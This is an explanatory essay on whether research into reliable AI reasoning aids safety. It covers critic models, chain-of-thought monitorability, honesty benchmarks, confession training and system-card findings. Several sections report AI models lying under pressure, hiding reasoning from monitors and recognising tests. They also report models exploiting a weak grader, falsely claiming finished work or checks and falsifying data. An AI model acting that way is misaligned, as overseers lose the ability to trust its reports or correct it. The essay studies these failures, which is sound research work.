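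A critic could describe the same result as better mathematics, since all the main comparisons in the paper count correct final answers. The team predicted a gain in safety but didn't measure one. They didn't test whether seeing the step scores helped people judge solutions better. They also didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't tell whether such training would make it safer. The negative tax also supports the critic, since a method that companies adopt because it makes their models stronger may bring dangerous AI closer.

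### What training has used since

Much of the reasoning training since then has nevertheless relied on outcomes, partly because of cost. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Training directly on step scores is also risky because the model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better, according to *VeriGate* (2026). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in MATH, and do worse than models that criticise a solution in words.

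*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that keeps the idea but replaces the human labels with ones generated automatically or taken from formal verification tools. Its own method uses a program to check each step against a rule for what that kind of step may take in and produce. Persuasive wording can't sway the program, but someone first has to define what a valid step looks like, so the method can't be used for most conceptual arguments.

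*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* goes further by training a verifier without step labels. The verifier writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution, and is rewarded only when its final verdict is right. It is more likely to reach the right verdict when it judges the individual steps accurately, so training also improves its step-checking. If this works widely, capabilities researchers will get step-checking with little extra work in areas where correct verdicts are easy to obtain, which do not include alignment plans.

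### Critics that advise a person

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to explain errors instead of scoring steps. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, usually code, and comments on passages it quotes from the answer. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by using a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2".

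To train CriticGPT, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors had access to a critic model and were asked to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

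Planting bugs in the code addresses a small version of the problem in Wentworth's story. A contractor who doesn't know what is wrong with some code may reward the critique that sounds best, but one who planted the bug can check whether a critique found it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 judged that comparison.

People who compared critiques of ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes preferred the model's critique to a contractor's in 63 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent of cases when the bugs had been planted. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries. Some people could surely have written better critiques than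 the model, but these were the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data.

The team also let contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The table shows how the combinations compared.

| Reviewer | How complete the critiques were | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Least complete | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more complete | Most |
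| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as complete as CriticGPT alone | In between |

So the person's main contribution was to remove false alarms, which were common. The team called the rate "still quite high" even after training had reduced it. Critiques that make more claims catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that can make critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance would help reviewers most.

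In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in 6 percent of cases. Part of the difference may come from CriticGPT having chosen which answers were reviewed, but choosing which answers to check is a large part of a supervisor's job.

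This training may also have improved error-finding more than ordinary progress would have. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. Ren and colleagues require safety work to produce this sort of disproportionate gain. However, the estimate is a rough extrapolation for the type of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On natural bugs, a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT. The estimate also doesn't show how much the training would help a model write better code.

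### What a critic adds for the supervisor

McAleese and colleagues distinguish their work from self-correction, in which a model uses criticism to improve its own answer. They say scalable oversight tries to improve a human judge, not the underlying model. In practice the two are hard to separate. Companies use people's ratings to train models, so a judge who catches more bugs will tend to produce a model that writes better code. A company can also use a good critic to train a model directly, as DeepSeek did when it used its verifier to train a prover without a person judging each proof.

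A critic helps a supervisor when an error is easier to recognise than to find. She might need an hour to discover that a long proof is circular, but if a critic says that line 14 assumes the conclusion, she can check that line without having to trust the critic. A false alarm takes her a minute to check. Conceptual arguments are harder to check this way. When Claude Opus 4 praised a critique that three experts had rated at or near 0, a reader without their training could easily have agreed with the model, and would then have been trusting one model's judgment in place of another's.

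Critic models could also correct what training rewards. If Greenblatt is right that poor grading teaches models to oversell their work, a critic that exposes flaws in supposedly perfect answers would address the cause directly. McAleese and colleagues didn't test this because training whole models with and without the critic's help was too expensive. They warned that a critic might also introduce new biases.

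Later studies with people are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants knew an AI system was usually but not always right. The simple forms of help it tested gave no overall advantage. In one experiment, showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong. In the other, people who did their own research online became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. The paper also reanalyses earlier, more positive results and concludes that they were probably due in part to people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

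The study recommends comparing any method of supervision with simply trusting the model, which can be surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. A reviewer who accepts everything reaches the correct verdict 80 times. Another reviewer uses a critic and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but false alarms lead her to reject 15 right ones, so she is correct only 75 times. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should have trusted the model. But she accepted half as many wrong answers, and if one of those she caught was a flawed plan for aligning superintelligence, catching it matters far more than the 15 unnecessary rejections.

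This pattern seems to be common. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Those studies cover many kinds of task, and few people building a safety case would want to remove the human just because average performance was higher without one.

Supervisors now also have to check AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer. In three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read the usual long record of an agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context, but it could also make them rely on the agent too much. Better displays may therefore provide some of the benefit that safety researchers want from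 error-finding, without giving a model new abilities.

### Metacognition

A critic checks the model's work from outside, whereas metacognition would let the model do more of the checking itself while it thinks. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) defines metacognition as the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes. Demski used the word more narrowly, to refer to knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The broader definition includes noticing that an approach isn't working, deciding to reconsider a question, and stopping when further checks would add nothing.

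An alignment researcher argued in 2026 that making models better at finding and correcting errors could help alignment on balance, even though it would also improve capabilities. The researcher thinks people catch mistakes through many habits that have become automatic, so they use them without noticing and rarely write them down. That would make these habits harder for a language model to learn from text than facts or grammar. If so, models will be clever in many ways and still bad at catching their own mistakes.

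Much of the hoped-for benefit is help with conceptual questions. The researcher suspects that people are confused about alignment partly because nobody has the time or impartiality to read everything and work out which arguments answer which. A model with good metacognition might do this about as well as a person, but much faster. If everyone who asked it whether building superhuman AI is safe got the answer that nobody knows, that alone might persuade some people to slow down.

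The researcher also expects more consistent behaviour. A model about to cheat on a software test might first reason that cheating goes against nearly all its instructions. This would help only if the model's values were mostly good to begin with, since a badly misaligned model would also become more competent.

Like Demski's case, the argument depends on whether the gains in catching errors would outpace the capabilities that come with them. The researcher says this is uncertain and that even a small speedup could be disastrous, but published anyway, partly because others were already working on metacognition.

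One reader of the argument expected better metacognition to reduce slop a lot in programming but only slightly in conversation, where models still learn to please people. The researcher agreed that this pressure would remain. Another reader said that AI already does excellent mathematics with little sign of self-awareness, and suggested training a model to be capable but poor at metacognition. Such an experiment could show how far capability can be separated from metacognition, which anyone estimating the rate would need to know.

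### How well do models watch themselves?

The argument relies heavily on one comparison between people and models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 192,000 records of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, looking for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or going back after a mistake. The models used nearly all of them, and differed from people mainly in when they monitored their own thinking.

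On a matched set of 30 problems, people monitored their goals and their own limits more when a problem had no fixed procedure than when it was well defined, while models monitored both less. Models also checked their steps much less on problems without a fixed procedure, while people checked about as much on both kinds. Li and colleagues note that one would expect this if models learned to check themselves by training on problems with checkable answers. It also fits Cooper and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary training neglects conceptual reasoning.

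The team then gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. For a moral or political dilemma, models were to identify the conflicting positions, then list possible resolutions, then trace what follows from each. The models that had ranked in the top third for accuracy gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems (18.8 on dilemmas) and 5.9 on well-defined ones. Those in the bottom third did slightly worse overall than before, apparently because following the instructions was itself demanding.

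These results tentatively suggest a favourable rate, with larger gains where answers are hard to check. Dilemmas have no answer key, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written out the instructions. Some of the gain may therefore only mean that the models' answers became more like Claude's. The models were also fairly small open ones, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the systems that companies now use for research.

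Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, have stronger evidence that models fail to use abilities they have, because a program checked the logic. They asked 24 models to write proofs in a very simple formal language and, separately, to judge whether conclusions follow from given premises. Models often made a faulty inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when it was presented alone. This is like concluding "it is raining" from "it is raining or snowing" in the middle of a proof, but rejecting that step when asked about it separately. Even the best models did this often, including some that did well on the separate tasks.

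A supervisor can use this without making the model more capable. She can split a proof into steps and show each one to a fresh copy of the model. Greenblatt did something similar when he asked a model whether its work had any issues, and it promptly named one. Training the model to use this knowledge while it writes would improve its proofs and would be capabilities work by the property test. It would also weaken the warning, as with consistency checks.

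Even a formal check needs careful design. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks, a model may take a large step as long as the conclusion follows. Before the researchers limited each step to five premises, some OpenAI models produced one-line proofs that were valid but explained nothing, because they only stated that the conclusion followed from everything given.

Some kinds of metacognition would do more to help people check a model's work than to improve it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose that, for every claim a proof depends on, a system should derive the claim, cite a source it has checked, or mark the claim as unverified. Marking claims as unverified might not make a model better at mathematics, but it would show the reader which lines to check first.

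### Does better reasoning stay readable?

All this assumes that people can learn something from the reasoning a model writes down, called its chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect what the model is doing. To test faithfulness, a researcher can add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions using it.

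Li and colleagues found that people's reasoning shows signs of mistakes more clearly than models' reasoning does. When people got a problem wrong, they spent 25 percent of their reasoning on monitoring and managing their thinking, compared with 17 percent when they got it right, and some said outright that they were bad at that sort of problem. Their reasoning also scored 77 percent higher for coherence when the answer was right than when it was wrong. For models, that gap was less than a quarter as large. Models checked their work less when they were wrong (they checked individual steps 71 percent less), but their text still read smoothly.

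A reader who judges an argument by its coherence will therefore miss many of a model's mistakes. A monitor might do better by looking for missing checks, although a model could learn to write "let me verify this" without verifying anything. The exact percentages in this study matter less than the difference in pattern, because GPT-4.1 did the labelling and people speaking aloud leave out steps that a model writes down.

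There is a good argument that a system that reasons in text is safer than an equally capable one that doesn't. Of two models with the same scores on every test, one might write out its intermediate steps in English while the other does all its thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read. A supervisor can check the first model's notes for a circular step or a plan to cheat, but she sees only the result from the second. The first model loses this advantage if its notes are misleading and she trusts them too much.

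A model's written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues whose title states this conclusion: "When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors." A model can decide on an answer to an easy question and write a justification afterwards, but on a hard question it needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results.

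Whether research on reliable reasoning helps supervisors may depend on whether the better reasoning happens in writing or inside the model. A method that gets a model to check its work in writing gives people more to read. A looped model instead passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can think for longer without writing more. The paper on looped models cites a September 2026 post reporting that, in one setting, models of this general type were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones. OpenAI reported the same month that monitorability had fallen in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

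Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. If developers punish a model whenever its chain of thought reveals cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this risk and a 2026 paper that found models can learn to obscure their reasoning even when only their output is supervised, and that this behavior can spread to new tasks.

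This complicates the safety argument for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues listed rewarding the chain of thought directly as an advantage of their method. That is fairly safe in mathematics, where graders can tell whether a step is valid. But if graders can only tell whether a step looks reasonable, the same method could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks reasonable, and supervisors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

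Developers could make readable reasoning a goal in its own right. *Monitorability Is Trainable* is about improving monitorability in the later stages of training. Work like this has a better claim to be safety work than most research on reliable reasoning, because it can succeed even if the model's answers get no better. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers what companies disclose about monitorability and cites a Redwood Research proposal to track how new model designs affect it.

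Outsiders often can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries. Anthropic's system could return the full text or a summary, but it left the reasoning out by default for the Fable and Mythos models. A company may have good commercial reasons for this, and its own staff can still monitor the full reasoning. But an outside researcher who wants to know whether a model's reasoning was sound, and not just whether its answer was right, may have to rely on a summary that another model wrote.

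## Do models that reason better report more honestly?

Someone who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning has to rely on the model's own report for much of what it did. Supporters of reliability research can also argue that the research should make these reports more honest, because a model that can't keep track of its own reasoning can't report truthfully on what it did or how sure it is.

At most, this shows that good reasoning is necessary for honest reports, not that it is enough. An accountant needs complete receipts to give a true account of the money, but could still lie about it after seeing them all.

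### Ignorance, overconfidence and dishonesty

A model's report can be false because the model lacks the correct information. If it learned the wrong date for a treaty from an inaccurate web page, it will repeat that date when asked. The report is inaccurate but honest, because it matches what the model believes.

A model may also fail to detect that it lacks an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

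A model may also give a false report despite having the information to give a true one. For example, a coding agent might skip the tests because they take too long, then write in its final message that every test passed, even though it has a record of its own actions.

Better reasoning should reduce a model's ignorance, and a model that catches its own errors should be less overconfident. It is less clear that either would reduce dishonesty, since a model could use better reasoning to make a false report more convincing.

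These failures can look the same in a model's output. DeepSeek-V3 may have had no internal sign that it was guessing, or it may have had one and answered anyway. Researchers therefore need tests that measure a model's beliefs separately from its statements.

### Lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built such a test. Ren had also led the work on safetywashing, and the team complained that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. MASK has 1,500 examples, and each one concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works like this:

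1. The model gets a prompt that puts it under pressure to misstate the fact. It might have to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a false number.
2. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also gets two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another model works out which version of the fact each response commits to, and a program compares them.

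A model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth. A model that dodges the question or has no consistent belief doesn't count as lying.

None of the 30 models was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Among the well-known models that the team singled out, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9 versus 53.5 percent), but OpenAI's o3-mini lied slightly more often than GPT-4o (48.6 versus 44.5 percent).

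Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 87.3 percent. They also tended to lie more often. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty, scored as the share of examples without a lie, was −59.9 percent.

The negative correlation may be partly an effect of the scoring. A model counts as lying only when it contradicts a consistent belief, and bigger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 40 of 100 examples and contradicts it in 20. Its honesty score is 80. A large model that has a consistent belief in 80 examples and contradicts it in 40 scores only 60, although both models lie in half the examples where they have a belief. The result is therefore weak evidence that scale makes models less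 honest. But even the most honest of the well-known models lied in more than a quarter of cases, so scale clearly hadn't solved the problem.

Other results suggest that honesty depends on a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. The team measured how strongly models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less. Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest and truthful raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percent, though the instruction gave them no new facts. The team also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier statements, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6 percent of the time.

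MASK is a limited measure of whether a model will report honestly to its supervisor. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure MASK uses, and in some of them the prompt encourages a false story or directly asks for disinformation. A model that writes a misleading press release on request has lied by MASK's standard, but it may still tell its user truthfully whether it ran the tests.

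### Questions without an answer

MASK sets aside the cases in which a model has no belief to report. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do when they shouldn't answer a question outright. If someone says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, the model should say that the dose depends on the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 such questions. Some lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. Others have no known answer, depend on personal views or concern events after the model's training.

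The team measured the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing. Another model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human judgments on 88 percent of a hand-checked sample. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the abstention rate.

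Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. When the researchers deleted everything before the final question in standard problems, the reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the problem anyway.

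Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and it got worse at abstaining on one set of impossible word problems. R1 showed the same pattern, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In Tülu 3, a series of open models saved after each stage of training, abstention improved on most kinds of question during the early stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

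So better reasoning can reduce one kind of error and increase another. But these were open models from early 2025, and their training didn't reward them for declining to answer. The result applies to reasoning training as developers practised it then, and a different reward might well have changed it.

The models may also have detected their limits without fully reporting them, because their chains of thought expressed more doubt than their final answers did. The doubt s1.1 expressed is weak evidence of this, because its developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise itself whether or not it has a reason to doubt. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it isn't.

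Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a similar gap between how confident a model says it is when asked and the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. Studies consistently find that the probabilities are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so much of the information about whether an answer is right doesn't reach the user.

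The gap also appears in how answers are worded. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. A reader who used the hedges to guess which of two answers was correct would have done little better than chance. When a question didn't specify its subject, models that answered anyway usually assumed one without telling the user. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the assumption or the missing context.

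### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain overconfident answers in two stages. The first is the initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a true sentence with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given sentence is true. For this task they imagine a test in which half the sentences are valid and half are random errors. In simplified form, their result is

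error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid sentences ÷ number of false ones) − (a calibration term that is usually small).

If a person never appears in the training data, no pattern helps a model identify their birthday, so the model does no better than chance on the test, and its error rate there is 0.5. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so if the model names a date, it will be wrong at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, of the time, as one would expect from a random guess. The same analysis covers facts the model has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

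A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". The second stage of the explanation is about why it doesn't, even after companies train it further to be helpful and accurate. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets a quarter right.

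| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if each mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Under the usual scoring, the guesser wins by 10 points and makes 30 false statements. If the scoring instead deducts k points for each mistake, a guess with probability p of being right raises the expected score only when p > k(1 − p), or p > k/(1 + k). To maximize its score, a model should always answer when there is no penalty, answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure if the penalty is 1, and answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure if the penalty is 3.

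Tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance are a problem for the argument that better reasoning leads to honest reports. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own limits would get the highest score by guessing whenever it was unsure. If developers train models to do well on such tests, better self-knowledge won't make the models more willing to admit ignorance.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and the programming test SWE-bench. It adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so training on their ratings also discourages models from expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues don't think a few more tests for made-up facts would help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the field to change how it scores the benchmarks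 developers already compete on.

Their account of the first stage is a mathematical argument, but their claim about scoring is partly about what developers do, so it needs evidence from real training. The drop in abstention after Tülu's last training stage fits that claim well. Training can also create the opposite incentive. DeepSeek's mathematics system earned part of its reward for judging its own proofs accurately, even when they were wrong.

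### Paying a model to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to reward honesty separately from success at the task. In late 2025 they introduced "confessions", which *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail. After finishing a task, the model is prompted to write a second text listing what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and anything it was unsure about. A judge model rewards this confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task and admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and also gets the reward for the confession.

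Barak and colleagues use an example to explain why a model that fools the judge of its task wouldn't also fool the judge of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming problem properly but a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose also that denying the cheating in its confession would work half the time. Telling the truth is easier, because the model can show how it tricked the tests, and the judge has only that one claim to check. Honesty earns more reward as long as an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

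The team tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. Models had to write texts in which every sentence had a set number of words. One model, writing a letter from a chef who tries tennis, wrote in its chain of thought that the counts might not be exact. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts. During training, the judge got worse at catching such failures because the model being trained learned to exploit it. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising and ended near 100 percent.

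Training changed the model's reports mainly when it had misbehaved. After training, the model was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, whereas before it had often said only that it wasn't sure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, about deliberately scoring badly to avoid some consequence. According to the researchers, the apparent failures were mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

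Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. Confession training therefore addresses dishonesty but leaves much of the overconfidence. If Wentworth's imaginary safety team asked for a confession along with a plan to align superintelligence, a model that had overlooked the flaw in its plan would have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues also say that a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention what nobody thought to ask about. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read the chain of thought did better than one that read the confession.

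### False claims about finished work

Companies now test models for dishonest reports before release and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, for example that they had completed an action, checked a result or left something running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the models had to answer a question that called for a web search, but the search tool was broken. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

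Anthropic's models have improved in a similar way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models avoided making things up when a prompt called for a tool they didn't have. Earlier models often wrote out fake commands and results. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided this 35.1 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so only 26 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 84.8 percent. When a file or other necessary input was missing, which is close to what AbstentionBench tests, Mythos Preview avoided inventing it 93.8 percent of the time. According to the notes, it also beat its predecessors on MASK, so a very capable model can score well on honesty.

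These gains don't show that better reasoning caused the honesty. Opus 4.6 came after Opus 4.5 and did worse on the missing tools, which is hard to explain if honesty follows from general ability. OpenAI says it changed many things to align Astra, including the mix of its initial training data and how it grades answers during reinforcement learning, where it penalises cheating. Astra also reasons better than Sol, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

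The problem hasn't gone away either. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' real coding tasks with both models, and a monitor raised a low-severity flag on 13.6 percent of them for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity behaviour. The blogger thezvi discusses the failures that Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 4.8 in a post titled *Claude Opus 4.8*. The model reported that it was monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't, and it made up a check it had never run. thezvi commented that the model could have done the work and simply didn't, which makes these failures look more like dishonesty than a lack of skill.

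Some of the improvement may also come from models getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put Astra in a simulated research project and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about alignment in either direction. *Section 4a*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes reasoned, without writing it down, about how a grader would see its work.

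A model that reasons better about its situation can work out when its honesty is being tested. Honest behaviour in a test then tells us less about whether the model is honest elsewhere, even as companies have their best test results to show.

### What the safety label can cover

Better reasoning reduces ignorance, and it probably gives a model better internal information about its own limits. Steyvers and Peters write that the confidence of larger and more sophisticated models tends to match their accuracy more closely and to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Developers who want stronger models will therefore produce much of this improvement anyway. Steyvers and Peters also expect better metacognition to help AI direct its own learning and seek out what it doesn't know. They welcome this as a step towards more capable AI, though someone worried about fast progress would see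 it as a drawback.

Models need separate training, or at least different scoring, to tell users about their doubts. Like research on monitorability, this work can pass the property test, because the model doesn't have to get better at the task. For example, a model that learns to answer "I don't know" to 40 questions hasn't gained any knowledge. Confession training is similar, though a company could use the confessions to find where its models cheat and then train stronger ones.

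The case for calling this research safety work is weaker if we judge it by its effect on total risk. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents from making false claims about finished work, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already working on this, so extra safety researchers may add little.

Better reasoning could add more to honest reporting on questions that have no answer key. A developer can penalise a wrong answer only if someone knows it is wrong, so the scoring that Kalai and colleagues want can't directly teach a model to admit that it doesn't know whether an alignment plan will work. Demski's argument against slop depends most on that admission, which would have to carry over from subjects where people can check the answers.

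There is some reason to hope that a model trained to admit ignorance in one subject could learn to do so in others. In AbstentionBench, training focused on mathematics and science made models less willing to abstain on questions about quite different subjects, so the habit of always answering carried over. To test whether the habit of admitting ignorance spreads as easily, researchers could reward abstention in mathematics and then give the model conceptual arguments that experts have already rated.

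## Does reliable reasoning make it safer to delegate work to AI?

Someone who gives an AI agent a week of research can't watch every step. She has to hope that it makes few serious mistakes and that she can find the ones it makes. More reliable reasoning should reduce the number of mistakes, but it can also change which kinds remain, and some kinds are much harder to find than others.

### Two ways to be wrong

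Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias and variance. Suppose a model answers the same four-option question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. If its answers range over all four options, much of its error is variance. For squared errors, the relation is

error = bias² + variance.

An agent might estimate what share of a budget a project will use. If its estimates over many runs are 0.2 too high on average, the squared bias is 0.04. If they also have a variance of 0.12, the total error is 0.16. Variance makes up 75 percent of that error, a share the paper calls error-incoherence.

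Suppose the agent's owner runs it 12 times and averages the results. If the runs are independent, their scatter partly cancels out and the variance falls to 0.12 ÷ 12 = 0.01. The bias doesn't change, because it is the same in every run. The total error falls to 0.05, less than a third of what it was, but 80 percent of that is bias. The owner will see far fewer wild estimates, but nearly all her estimates will be too high by a similar amount, and running the agent again won't reveal the bias.

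### What happens as models think longer and get bigger

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI will fail. It could skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which should show up as bias, or it could be what they call a hot mess, a system whose failures don't serve any goal.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were the question sets GPQA and MMLU, real software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the software bugs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so a model that failed the same tests every time counted as biased.

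| What changed | What happened to the variance share |
|---|---|
| The model reasoned for longer or took more actions | Rose for every model and task |
| A larger Qwen3 model answered easy questions | Fell |
| A larger Qwen3 model answered the hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| The model got a larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| The team averaged several answers | Fell |

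Models produce longer reasoning on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result for reasoning length. To check this, the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median had a clearly higher variance share than shorter ones, although both groups were right about equally often.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As size increased, bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest ones, so inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the remaining error.

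Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

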